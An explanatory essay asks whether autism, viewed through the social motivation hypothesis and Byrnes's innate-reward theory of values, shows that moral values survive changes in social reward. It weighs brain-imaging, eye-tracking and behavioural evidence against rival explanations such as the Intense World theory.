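# Autism, Social Reward and the Robustness of Human Values

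## Why would autism test where values come from?

Autism is a developmental condition that varies widely between people. Clinicians diagnose it from differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behaviour and sensory differences. Researchers have long disagreed about how to explain it. According to one account, the social motivation hypothesis, autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life than other people do.

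That account bears on the much older question of where moral values come from. One common answer is that people care about others because other people's company, happiness and approval feel good. If so, someone who gets much less pleasure from those things should have different values. Autistic people may be a large group for whom these rewards differ, and researchers can check whether their values differ too.

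Philosophers came to a version of this test through empathy. Jeanette Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, started from psychopaths, whose indifference to morality people usually attribute to a lack of empathy. Many writers have said that autistic people also lack empathy, but Kennett saw no clear sign that they share the psychopath's amoralism. De Vignemont and Frith's *Autism, Morality and Empathy* addresses the same puzzle of why autistic people have a sense of morality when psychopaths do not, if both groups have trouble with empathy. But "empathy" covers more than one ability, and none of them is the same as reward.

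### The range of autism

WHO's *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide was autistic in 2021, though rates differ a lot between studies. Epocrates' *CDC reports on prevalence, early identification of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) gives a much higher US rate among eight-year-olds of 32.2 per 1,000, or about 1 in 31. Some autistic people live independently and others need care all their lives. Their intellectual ability ranges from profound impairment to well above average, and 39.6% of autistic children in the US data had an intellectual disability. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, reflects this variation with three levels of severity. People at Level 1 need the least support and people at Level 3 the most (*Expanding Understanding of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Girls and Women*).

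*Autism spectrum disorder*, a critical history of the diagnosis, traces how the category widened. Autism entered the diagnostic manual in 1980 as a condition marked by aloneness, insistence on sameness and impaired language. In 1994 the manual added Asperger disorder, for people with good language and no intellectual impairment. The 2013 edition combined these into one diagnosis, which clinicians can give to people of any age and any level of intelligence.

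Autism is such a wide category that the people in it may well not all share one change in reward. A questionnaire about moral dilemmas also reaches only people who can read and answer it, so its results could hold for one part of the spectrum without showing whether they hold for the rest.

### How a reward becomes a value

An innate reward is a signal, built in by the genome, that makes some experiences good or bad before any learning. For example, relief from hunger is good and pain is bad. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases his theory of human motivation on these signals. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers.

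The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is largely hardwired, runs some basic reactions on its own, and sends the Learning Subsystem the rewards that shape what it learns. On this view, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, and a squirrel ends up burying nuts because its brainstem rewards doing so.

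When a child tries chocolate cake for the first time, signals from the tongue go to both parts of the brain. The cortex learns what cake tastes like, while the brainstem, which has had its taste circuits since birth, responds to sugar in a hungry body with a burst of reward. The learning part then links that reward to whatever was active just beforehand, such as the sight of the cake or the idea of eating it. From then on the child wants cake, and may ask to walk past the bakery. The child has learned these desires from an innate reward, without any gene that specifies bakeries.

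Values could form in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a similar theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In their example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. The person then develops a lasting desire for friendship.

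In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate reward. He reasons that a chain of "why should I?" questions has to stop somewhere. If you tell people they ought to put pebbles in their ears, they will ask why, and repeating that they ought to won't persuade them. Only something they already find motivating can. Byrnes thinks innate social drives provide that motivation for ethics.

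Autism is an especially sharp test because of one detail of the theory. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that when a learned desire stops predicting reward, the brain soon unlearns it. If so, a value cannot last for decades after its reward has gone. If concern for other people persists where social reward is very weak, then either some other reward sustains it or this part of the theory is wrong.

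### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Social reward is reward from other people's faces, company, approval or happiness. Byrnes thinks two components are probably the most important for moral reasoning. Sympathy Reward comes from believing that someone you care about feels good, and it is negative when you believe they feel bad. Approval Reward comes from believing that someone you care about thinks well of you. A woman who hears that her brother's operation went well gets Sympathy Reward even if he is a thousand miles away, because the belief is enough to trigger it. If she hears that he has been praising her to the nurses, she gets Approval Reward.

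Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward ought to have different effects. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes links Sympathy Reward to wanting people to have more pleasure and less suffering. He links Approval Reward to pride, self-image, respect for other people's preferences and adopting social norms as one's own. This suggests that someone with weak Sympathy Reward should mind suffering less, while someone with weak Approval Reward should care less about reputation and perhaps less about norms.

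All of this is one researcher's hypothesis. When Byrnes proposed the underlying brain circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he called his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". An admiring article in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

The labels are still useful because "social reward" covers several things. Byrnes suspects that the drive to think about and interact with other people has a separate circuit, and that loneliness has another. If he is right, a person could get very little reward from company and still find a friend's pain hard to bear. Evidence that autistic people enjoy parties less would then show nothing about Sympathy Reward.

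### The argument

The property in question is value robustness, the degree to which moral values stay the same when the innate rewards behind them change. The case for it from autism goes like this:

1. Autistic people's social reward differs substantially from other people's.
2. The difference appears early and is not itself a product of their values.
3. Autistic people's values are broadly human.
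4. So those values do not need typical social reward.

Byrnes has cited autism in passing to argue that general intelligence does not require typical social instincts. The claim about values is stronger and depends on all three premises.

### Is the difference in reward?

The way clinicians diagnose autism makes it easy to confirm the claim about reward by accident. They look for persistent difficulties with social give-and-take, nonverbal communication and relationships, and the clinical review *Autism* lists "absence of interest in peers" as a sign. A diagnosed group will tend to show less interest in peers than a comparison group because of how clinicians selected it, so that difference alone is not a finding about reward. A useful study has to measure reward separately, for instance by recording brain responses or testing how much effort people will make to see a smiling face.

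The premise would also fail if the difference were slight, or if only a minority of autistic people had it. It would fail for moral psychology if the difference affected only company and not sympathy or approval.

Differences in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, can also look like a change in reward from the outside. Suppose a man fails to comfort a colleague who has had bad news. He may be unmoved by her distress, or she may have said she was fine and he believed her. Sympathy Reward depends on believing that somebody feels bad, so if he never formed that belief, he could fail to comfort her even with an entirely typical reward system.

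Empathy divides along similar lines into cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person is feeling, and affective empathy, which means feeling something in response. Someone with low cognitive empathy and ordinary affective empathy would miss the cues that another person was distressed, then be upset on finding out. Affective empathy is close to Sympathy Reward, though it is a feeling rather than a signal that trains behaviour. Byrnes points out that Sympathy Reward makes other people's suffering unpleasant, and that looking away is an easy way to stop the unpleasantness. Someone who leaves the room when a friend starts to cry may therefore feel too little or too much, and an observer cannot tell which from that alone.

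Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is more common among autistic people but is not part of autism. A questionnaire might ask how much a person enjoys being with friends, or how upset they get when others are upset. Someone who struggles to read their own feelings may give low answers even if their emotional responses are ordinary. Unless researchers measure alexithymia separately, they can easily attribute its effects to autism, and then to differences in social reward.

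### Did the difference come first?

Signs of autism may emerge by 12–18 months, according to *Development and Validation of the Autism Behavior Assessment Scale (ABAS)*, and *Gangliosides and Cholesterol* gives a heritability of 70 to 90%, meaning that genetic differences account for most of the variation between people in whether they are autistic. Neither finding establishes the premise about reward, because a condition can be highly heritable while some of what usually comes with it develops through experience. A child whose classmates mock her for six years may well stop enjoying company, and a brain scan at fifteen would not show what her reward responses were like at two.

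A person's values could also affect how rewarding they find social contact. Someone who cares a great deal about honesty might dislike small talk and flattery for that reason. Their honesty would then have caused the loss of social reward, so it would be odd to say that it had survived that loss.

Age at diagnosis is little help in working out when a difference in reward began. *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults* notes that traits have to be present from early development but may not fully show until social demands exceed a person's capacities, and that learned strategies may mask them later. The best evidence would be a difference in reward among infants or toddlers, before years of rejection and before they have anything that could be called moral values. If the difference arose only in adolescence, the argument would be much narrower. It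 could not show that values form without that reward, though it might still show that they can outlast some of the reward they grew from, which would be a problem for the claim about unlearning.

### What it would take for values to survive

"Broadly human" is too vague to test as it stands. Researchers can test it at three levels: what people judge to be wrong, which values they rank highest, and how they act when it means giving something up.

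Judgment is the easiest level for values to pass. They pass if autistic people condemn roughly the same acts as everyone else, such as hitting a child or cheating a business partner. But shared judgments reveal little about motivation. Byrnes says he has known high-functioning sociopaths who can answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly but do not care about the answers.

Ranking values is harder. Two people can agree that cruelty and disloyalty are both wrong and still disagree about what to do when a friend asks them to cover up something cruel. Non-autistic people often disagree about such cases, so the reasonable standard is whether autistic people's priorities fall within the usual range. Costly action, such as giving away money one could keep or returning a wallet when nobody is watching, is harder still. The difference between knowing what is right and wanting to do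 it should also be clearest at this level.

A difference in either direction counts against strict robustness. If autistic people were more scrupulous about fairness than everyone else, few would call that a defect, but their values would still have differed along with their rewards. Stenning, who studies autistic life writing, objects to the assumption that autistic people fall short of a benchmark psychological makeup that is both common and morally valuable. The objection applies here because non-autistic people are the comparison group, and they too look away from suffering when looking is unpleasant.

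### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that values do not need *typical* social reward. They may still need some. A person with half the usual Sympathy Reward might still have enough to learn compassion, and nobody knows where the threshold lies, if there is one. Other innate rewards could also compensate for the reduction.

Upbringing could also explain any similarity between the values of autistic and non-autistic people. Byrnes warns that human social drives have always operated in people with human bodies, growing up in a human culture at human speed, and that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI system. Conversely, a shared culture might produce similar values from different drives. Autistic children mostly grow up among people with typical social reward, who teach them early what is cruel or unfair. Their values could be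 robust to a change in their own rewards and still depend on the rewards of the people who raised them.

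## What is the social motivation hypothesis, and does the evidence support it?

In *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) set out the version of the social motivation hypothesis that later researchers have mostly tested. They divide social motivation into three parts. Social orienting is the tendency for other people to catch one's attention. Seeking and liking means wanting other people's company and enjoying it. Social maintaining means keeping relationships going, for example by greeting people, hiding boredom and giving compliments. They argue that all three are weaker in autistic people from early in life, and that this causes much of the later difficulty in working out what others think and want.

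### The three parts

Attention is the easiest part of social motivation to measure. Infants prefer face-like patterns to scrambled ones, and people notice a change in a face more readily than a change in another object. Chevallier and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which autistic children looked more at the background of a photograph than at the friends chatting in it.

The argument about seeking and liking starts from an experiment in which toddlers could get a reward alone or with a partner, and strongly preferred working with a partner. Autistic children join in less readily. They are less likely to help unprompted when an adult drops something, or to try to get her to resume a game she has broken off. Autistic teenagers report less pleasure than other teenagers from social situations, but not from nonsocial ones. Half of autistic adults say they have no particular friends.

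Some of this is poor evidence about reward. Whether someone has friends depends partly on whether other people want to be friends with them, and a child may fail to help because he didn't realise that anyone wanted help. The teenagers' reports are more relevant, though they rely on the teenagers describing their own feelings accurately.

As for maintaining relationships, autistic people less often spontaneously greet people, say goodbye or laugh to be sociable, and they seem to adjust their behaviour less when somebody is watching. Again, this might be because these behaviours bring them little reward, or because nobody made the rules clear to them.

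The hypothesis covers the drive for company and cooperation, but not attachment to parents or sexual desire. Chevallier and colleagues think the drive for company and cooperation evolved because people who could not rely on others went hungry. Hadza hunters, for example, come home with nothing from over 90% of their hunts. Attachment and sexual desire evolved under different pressures, so they could be typical in someone whose drive for company is weak. Both do seem to be typical in autistic people. Autistic children respond to separation from a parent, and to the parent's return, much as other children do, and autistic adults want romantic partners. So even if the hypothesis is right, an autistic child still has strong bonds with particular people, and may learn to care about others through those bonds.

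### Wanting, liking and the brain

Reward has two components that can occur separately. "Wanting" is the pull towards something before one has it, and "liking" is the pleasure of getting it. Someone might enjoy every dinner with friends and still never feel like going. The two are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour. Babies lick their lips after a sweet drink, which is a fair sign of liking, but people stop doing this after infancy. Brain scans help because researchers can measure activity while a person waits for a reward and again when it arrives.

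Chevallier and colleagues trace social motivation to a circuit with three main regions. The amygdala steers attention towards things that matter biologically, such as eyes and faces. The ventral striatum tracks how strongly a person is drawn to a reward, whether it is a smile or money. The orbitofrontal cortex puts different rewards on a common scale so that a person can choose between them.

This circuit handles money as well as smiles, so a change in it would not necessarily affect only social reward. Oxytocin is one possible reason the change could be specifically social. This signalling molecule acts on the amygdala and part of the ventral striatum, and it may help the brain link social cues with reward. Mice without the oxytocin receptor call less when alone and have trouble telling other mice apart. Chevallier and colleagues suggested that oxytocin regulation might differ in autism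 and that oxytocin might be a promising treatment.

Later trials of oxytocin have not supported that idea. *Assessment of Reward-Related Brain Function After a Single Dose of Oxytocin*, a randomised trial, found no effect of the drug on activity in the ventral striatum while people waited for a reward. It also found no difference in that region between autistic and non-autistic people given a placebo. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports null or negative effects across several studies that used oxytocin to make social interaction more rewarding. The hypothesis has therefore lost support for the most specifically social part of its biology, though social reward could still be weak for some other reason.

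The early brain imaging evidence was also mixed. According to *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism*, four of the first five studies found weaker ventral striatum activity in autistic people for social or monetary reward. But in one of those four, autistic adults' response was weaker while they waited for money and was not weaker for faces, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Chevallier and colleagues accepted that nobody yet knew whether the difference was limited to social reward.

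### From weak reward to weak skill

The hypothesis is mainly about development:

1. A baby gets less reward than usual from faces and voices.
2. The baby therefore pays less attention to people and more to other things.
3. Less attention means less practice. A one-year-old who looks up when her father points at a dog learns a word, and also learns what pointing is for. A child who is watching the ceiling fan misses both.
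4. After years of this, the child is less skilled at reading people.

The older "mindblindness" account reverses the order of cause and effect. On this view, autistic children first have trouble with theory of mind, then lose interest in other people because they find them confusing. Both accounts predict an adult who spends less time with people and finds them harder to read, so researchers have to look at which difficulty comes first and who has each one.

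One of the four predictions Chevallier and colleagues derive from putting motivation first is that nearly all autistic people should have lower social motivation, while only some should have trouble with theory of mind. Many autistic people do pass false-belief tests, which ask them to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. But the evidence that lower motivation is universal comes largely from the diagnosis itself, which is circular. Chevallier and colleagues also acknowledge that some autistic people, whom clinicians call "active-but-odd", approach others eagerly in unusual ways and seem to have real social motivation.

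They also predict that differences in attention should appear before differences in theory of mind. So far they do, with some differences in attention visible by six months. However, researchers had not tested theory of mind in young autistic infants, although tests for that age exist, so part of the gap may only reflect what researchers had measured.

The hypothesis also predicts that anyone who gets little social input, autistic or not, should have trouble reading people. Typical infants who attend more to people do better on theory-of-mind tasks at preschool age, and some Romanian children who spent their infancy in institutions developed features resembling autism. These findings support the link between practice and skill, but they give no reason to think that weak reward causes the reduced practice in autism, because the Romanian infants lacked people to interact with rather than motivation.

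Finally, directing attention helps, as we would expect if the problem is attention. Autistic adults who do not spontaneously track other people's beliefs can do so when an experimenter asks them to. Autistic children follow someone's gaze when it helps them solve a task. In one autistic patient, the brain area that usually responds to faces responded to characters from the cartoon *Digimon*, a special interest, but not to human faces. These results count against the view that autistic people lack these abilities. They don't explain why the attention is missing, and low reward is only one possible reason.

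### Looking at eyes in the first two years

The best-known infant evidence comes from *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (Jones and Klin, 2013), which enrolled 110 babies. Of these, 59 had an autistic sibling, which made them much more likely than average to be autistic. At ten ages between 2 and 24 months, the babies watched videos of caregivers while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Clinicians assessed the children at age three. Thirteen met the criteria for autism, but too few were girls to analyse, so the main comparison is between 11 autistic boys and 25 non-autistic boys.

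At two months both groups looked at eyes about equally. Over the next four months, eye-looking rose by about 3.6% a month in the non-autistic boys and fell by about 4.8% a month in the autistic boys. By 24 months the autistic boys were looking at eyes about half as much as the others and at objects about twice as much. Autistic boys whose eye-looking declined more steeply had more marked social difficulties later (r = −0.75), although with 11 boys the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.27 and −0.93.

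Jones and Klin had expected autistic babies to look less at eyes from birth, but their data contradicted this. The result can still fit the social motivation hypothesis. Newborns may look at eyes by reflex, and babies may keep doing it only if they find it rewarding. A baby with weak social reward would then start out looking normally and gradually stop. But the eye tracker didn't measure whether babies enjoyed looking, and a baby who found eyes unpleasantly intense would also stop.

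Other infant research is consistent with this. Unruh and Mosconi's review *Reward processing differences in autism* (2026) reports that autistic toddlers as young as 12 months turn towards faces and their own name less than toddlers with other developmental delays do, so a general delay does not explain the difference. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* reports that babies who later receive an autism diagnosis express less positive emotion during social interaction. Expressed emotion comes closer to measuring pleasure than looking does, though a baby can enjoy something without smiling.

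This reasonably supports the claim that the difference comes early, since something about social engagement changes in the first year. It remains unclear whether what changes is reward.

### What a face is worth

In *Increased reward value of non-social stimuli in children and adolescents with autism*, Watson, Miller and colleagues (2015) measured how much 12 autistic and 22 non-autistic young people wanted to see pictures by testing whether they would give up money to see them. On each trial, the participant chose between a scrambled picture and a real one. Choosing the scrambled picture always earned the same amount of money, while choosing the real one earned less, the same or more, depending on the block of trials. Participants heard coins jingle for longer when they had earned more. Anyone who kept choosing the real picture when it earned less was in effect paying to see it.

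Watson and colleagues expected the autistic group to pay less than the other group to see smiling faces, but it did not. Both groups chose faces 51–55% of the time when faces paid less than the scrambled picture, and 58–61% of the time when they paid more. Autistic participants chose pictures of trains, electronics and other subjects that interest many autistic people 62–70% of the time, compared with about 55% for the other group, and were willing to give up money to see them. Everyone saw the same stock pictures, so the study may understate how much autistic people would pay to see their own favourite subjects.

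With only 12 autistic participants, Watson and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference in the value of faces. Seeing a photograph of an unfamiliar child is also very different from spending an afternoon with a friend. Still, the task avoids the main weakness of questionnaires, which require people to describe their feelings.

Other behavioural experiments have had conflicting results. Watson and colleagues describe one in which autistic children were as willing as others to work to see faces, and another in which autistic participants did as well as non-autistic ones when playing for either money or social rewards. But autistic children in one study responded faster for money than for social reward. In another, autistic people rated praise and criticism much as others did, but learned more slowly when the feedback was social. A review by Bottini, cited in *Functional Connectivity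 During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents* (Xie, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2026), found unusual responses to social reward in 15 of 27 studies. If social reward were drastically weaker in most autistic people, one would expect many more of these studies to find unusual responses.

Some autistic children are certainly motivated by social contact. Therapists and teachers use rewards to encourage behaviour, and *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites several studies in which time with adults or other children worked as a reward for autistic children.

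### Brain responses to smiles, money and special interests

Researchers usually express a difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For comparison, the *d* for the height difference between men and women is well over 1.

*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (Clements et al., 2018) pooled 13 brain-imaging studies covering 259 autistic people and 246 others. The autistic groups' response in part of the striatum was weaker by almost the same amount for social rewards (*d* = −0.25) and non-social rewards, such as money (*d* = −0.22). Their response to special interests was stronger (*d* = 0.42), though the true value could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.78.

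Clements and colleagues concluded that the social motivation hypothesis should be broadened to say that autistic people process rewards in general differently. When they separated waiting for a reward from receiving it, autistic people seemed to respond less than non-autistic people while waiting for social rewards and more on receiving them, with the reverse for non-social rewards. But only three studies had separated these phases for social reward, which is too little evidence to base a theory on.

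Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*, then tested that pattern using brain scans of 212 autistic and 181 non-autistic people aged 7 to 30. Earlier studies had scanned between 13 and 39 people per group. The data came from LEAP, a European project that follows autistic and non-autistic people in several countries.

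In the task, an arrow appeared on a screen. If it pointed up, the participant could win something by pressing a button quickly after a flash. If it was horizontal, there was nothing to win. In one version the prize was a picture of a two-euro or two-pound coin, and in the other a picture of a smiling woman. The response to the arrow measures wanting, and the response to the coin or smile measures liking.

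While waiting for a smile or money, autistic participants had a weaker response in the ventral striatum, with *d* = −0.39 on the left side and −0.44 on the right for both rewards combined. The gap was not significantly larger for smiles than for money, although Baumeister and colleagues note that even a study of this size could not reliably detect a very small difference between the two. Unruh and Mosconi's review describes the LEAP result as a weaker response to *social* reward, which makes it sound more supportive of the original hypothesis than it is.

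When the reward arrived, the autistic group responded slightly more strongly than the other group (*d* = 0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no sign that smiles were less pleasant to the autistic participants. The opposite effects for smiles and money that Clements and colleagues had reported did not appear either.

Two further results make it harder to treat this response as the cause of autism's social features. People with more autistic traits did not have weaker responses, either across the whole sample or within the autistic group, though we would expect them to if weak reward drove the social differences. The reduction was also clearest in autistic people without signs of ADHD, while those with signs of ADHD did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

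The distinction between waiting for a smile and receiving one matters for the argument about values because, in Byrnes's theory, the innate reward comes when the smile appears, while the pull of the arrow is learned from earlier smiles. Taken at face value, the LEAP result means that the groups differ in the learned pull but have roughly the same innate reward. But brain responses to a reward depend on how far it exceeds expectations, so a person who expected little after seeing the arrow may respond strongly to an ordinary smile. The result therefore does not prove that both groups enjoyed the smile equally.

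Autistic people's responses stand out most for their special interests. The Transmitter's *Reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features* describes a study by Benjamin Yerys and colleagues in which autistic children's reward regions responded much more strongly to short films about a favourite subject than to films of social scenes. Other children's reward regions responded similarly to both. Yerys suggests that the interests may gradually crowd out social life. If so, a boy who would rather read about trains than go to a party may get as much from the party as other children do, but far more from the trains.

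### How far the groups overlap

Even with a *d* of −0.44, the largest of the reductions above, the two groups look very similar. If responses in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, about 93% of autistic people fall within the range that covers the middle 95% of non-autistic people, and about 33% have a stronger response than the average non-autistic person. If you picked one person from each group at random, the non-autistic person would have the stronger response about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

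Noise could make the groups look more alike than they are. A ten-minute pair of scanner tasks measures a person's reward response only roughly, and random error widens the spread in both groups. If half the variation in the measurements were noise, the underlying *d* would be about −0.62. Even then, around nine in ten autistic people would be within the typical range.

A minority of autistic people may also account for most of the gap. An average reduction of 0.44 could come from one autistic person in five having a very large reduction while the other four have none. Chevallier and colleagues raised this possibility when they asked whether their theory applied to every subtype of autism. If it is right, the argument about values should be about that minority, and in a study comparing the moral judgments of a mixed group of autistic people with everyone else's, most of the autistic participants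 would have ordinary social reward.

### Newer experiments with more realistic social contact

A picture of an unfamiliar woman smiling is a weak social reward for pressing a button quickly. Xie and colleagues tried something closer to real contact. They scanned 43 autistic and 43 non-autistic children aged 7 to 14 during what the children thought was a live text chat with someone of their own age and gender. The children answered yes-or-no questions about themselves, and the other child appeared to reply with or without interest, though a computer generated the replies. On other trials, the children knew they were interacting with a computer.

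Both groups enjoyed chatting with the other child more than with the computer, and the size of this preference did not differ between them. But when the other child replied with interest, autistic participants had stronger connections between the amygdala and regions involved in working out what people think. Across both groups, children with stronger connections tended to report less enjoyment of the other child relative to the computer. Xie and colleagues suggest that the connections could reflect extra effort or greater sensitivity to social feedback, neither of which is the same as weak reward.

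An earlier paper from the same research group, *Social-interactive reward elicits similar neural response in autism and typical development* (2023), by McNaughton, Kirby and colleagues, compared activity within brain regions and found it similar in autistic and typically developing children. Most of the children took part in both studies, so the two papers should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The participants were also mostly boys, and their average IQs were about 115, so the results may not apply to autistic children with an intellectual disability.

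Some recent evidence favours a difference specific to social rewards. In *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards*, Haffey, Hsu and Chakrabarti (2025) showed 37 adults pictures of happy people and pictures of things like food and scenery. The two sets were closely matched in brightness, contrast and how much they stood out. Participants with more autistic traits gave lower ratings to the pictures of people (r = −0.49), but their ratings of the other pictures were unrelated to those traits (r = −0.02).

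This striking contrast comes from a small sample of the general population, and Haffey and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had an autism diagnosis. They also told participants to rate how happy each picture was, so someone who was slower to see happiness in a face could have given it a low rating while enjoying it as much as anyone else.

Unruh and Mosconi point to what may be stronger evidence. In a study that used pictures chosen for each participant, a frontal region that tracks the value of rewards responded less to familiar faces in autistic people than in others, but similarly to favourite objects. If this holds up, tests with strangers' faces may miss the real difference, because most people do not care much about a stranger's smile. However, the children in the live chat were also responding to a stranger, and they enjoyed it.

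*Reduced Affiliative Behavior in Autism Reflects Greater Dependence on Perceived Similarity* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new studies, measured behaviour in a game where players decided how to deal with a series of characters. The players were 714 adults online, half of them autistic, and another 225 in person. Autistic players were less friendly towards the characters on average in both samples, but those who generally saw the characters as similar to themselves were about as friendly as non-autistic players. The autistic players who saw the characters as different were much less friendly.

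If social reward were uniformly weak, we would expect a gap at every level of similarity, so this result does not fit that idea very well. But the effect is modest, explaining about 0.5% of the variation between people online and 2% in person. Causation could also run the other way, if people who like company come to see others as more like themselves.

### How large and how specific the change is

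Autistic people's response to social rewards seems to be reduced, but only slightly. Pooled brain studies suggest a reduction of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The largest single study suggests somewhat under half, though that estimate applies only to the time spent waiting for a reward. About half of behavioural experiments find a difference. A few autistic people may have a much larger reduction, but nobody has yet identified them as a group and measured it.

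The reduced response also mostly does not seem specific to social rewards. When researchers have compared responses to smiles and money in the same people, the response to money is usually reduced too. A general reduction need not change anyone's priorities, because someone who responds a little less to everything could still prefer friends to money by the usual margin. Stronger responses to special interests are more likely to change what a person chooses to do. The best evidence for an additional, specifically social difference comes from studies of familiar faces and of learning from social feedback.

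So it is doubtful that autistic people in general have *substantially* different social reward. Their values may be ordinary because their social rewards are fairly ordinary. Also, most of these experiments measured the appeal of a face, praise or a chat. Rewarding a fast button press with a smile might involve Approval Reward, but none of the tasks measured Sympathy Reward.

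## Do other explanations fit better than low social reward?

A girl might spend every lunch break in the school library for several reasons. She might get nothing out of other people's company, or enjoy it a bit but prefer her book. The canteen may be too loud and too full of faces for her to bear. Or she might love to eat with somebody, but the last few people she tried talking to laughed at her. In all four cases, a count of how often she eats with friends would be zero.

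These cases correspond to four possible kinds of change in social reward, and each has different consequences for the argument about values:

| Social reward is... | What she gets from a friend's company | What it would show if her values were ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | Her values do not need any social reward of her own |
| Reduced | Some pleasure, but less than most people get | Values can survive a reduction of about that size |
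| Too intense | So much stimulation that she often avoids it | Little about a loss of reward, unless avoidance leaves her with hardly any |
| Typical but expressed differently | Ordinary pleasure, which other people may not notice | Nothing about robustness, because the reward has not changed |

According to the social motivation hypothesis, social reward is reduced in autism. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism*, which supports this hypothesis, describes autism as an extreme case of reduced social interest. Most autistic people's measured responses to social reward are much stronger than the word "extreme" suggests, since it implies that the reward is nearly absent. In most rival explanations, social reward is too intense, or it is typical and something else gets in the way.

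### Wanting company without seeming to

In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019), developmental psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argue that researchers have misread autistic behaviour. They discuss four behaviours that people often take as signs of low social interest: making little eye contact, rarely pointing, repetitive movements such as hand-flapping, and echolalia (repeating other people's words). Each could have another explanation. Eye contact may be uncomfortable or make it harder to listen. Pointing takes motor control that some children lack. Flapping can calm a person down, and a child who repeats a question may be trying to keep the conversation going.

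Jaswal and Akhtar also point out that many autistic people say they want friends. *Testing the social motivation theory of autism* (Bagg, Pickard and colleagues, 2023) cites supporting evidence from interviews in which parents said that losing social contact during the Covid pandemic harmed their autistic children. It also cites Livingston, Shah and Happé, who argue that camouflaging, or hiding one's autistic traits, is a sign of unusually high social motivation. But someone who rehearses small talk before a party and sits on her hands so as not to flap may be trying to keep her job or stop people bullying her, so her effort doesn't show that she enjoys the party.

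*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries alongside the article, and some defended the hypothesis at least in part. Uljarević and colleagues accepted that the theory was imprecise but thought Jaswal and Akhtar's answer to it was even less precise. Fletcher-Watson and Crompton objected that some autistic people may well lack social motivation, and that this would not make them any less human. In their response, Jaswal and Akhtar continued to defend taking autistic people's accounts of themselves seriously.

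Jaswal and Akhtar's argument is strong against inferring low social reward from a lack of eye contact, but weaker against the hypothesis as a whole, because a good explanation of hand-flapping doesn't explain a weaker brain response while a person waits for a smile. Testimony also can't settle how strong a reward is, since someone can sincerely want friends and still get less out of an evening with them than other people would.

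Still, the testimony is a serious problem for the argument about values. The autistic people who can write about wanting friends are largely the same kind who can fill in a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. If social reward is typical in that group, finding that they have ordinary values doesn't show whether values are robust to low social reward, even if other autistic people have very little of it.

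### The Intense World theory

In *The Intense World Syndrome* (2007), Henry Markram, Tania Rinaldi and Kamila Markram proposed the Intense World theory, in which autistic people avoid social signals because the signals are too strong. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok compares this to watching the evening news through a rock concert's sound system. You would probably leave the room. If you stayed with your fingers in your ears, you would miss much of what the newsreader said, and an observer might think you were hard of hearing or had no interest in the news.

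Byrnes reproduces Hickok's account of the evidence in *The Intense World Theory of Autism*. The first evidence came from rats whose mothers had received valproic acid, a drug for seizures and bipolar disorder, during pregnancy. These rats interact less with other rats, repeat behaviours more, and are more anxious and more sensitive to sensory stimulation. The Markrams and their team found that local networks of neurons overreacted to stimulation in all three brain regions they tested. Neurons within a local circuit had 50% more direct connections than usual, and the networks rewired faster after a night of intense activity.

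If human brains work the same way, a baby might find a face overwhelming and look away. She would then miss out on social practice, as in the social motivation hypothesis, even though her initial social response was too strong rather than too weak.

The rat evidence applies only loosely to people. Children whose mothers took valproic acid during pregnancy are more likely to be autistic, but the estimate Hickok gives, 11 to 100 times more likely, is too wide to establish much beyond the direction. Most autistic people had no such exposure. And a rat that avoids other rats might be overwhelmed, frightened or just uninterested.

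Studies of people offer more direct evidence. In one brain-imaging study that Hickok describes, a region that handles faces responded more weakly in autistic participants than in others. Eye tracking showed that the autistic participants also spent less time looking at the eyes, and the longer they looked at them, the more the face region responded. Their amygdala responded more strongly to faces than other people's did. Bagg and colleagues cite two further studies in which high amygdala arousal accompanied less attention to eyes. Simple indifference to faces does not easily explain these results, though a strong amygdala response could mean that something is important, not necessarily that it is unpleasant.

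Some autistic people describe eye contact as unpleasant. Lars Perner, a professor at San Diego State University, says that looking someone straight in the face is "like hypnosis" and "very draining", which suggests that he is not indifferent to eyes.

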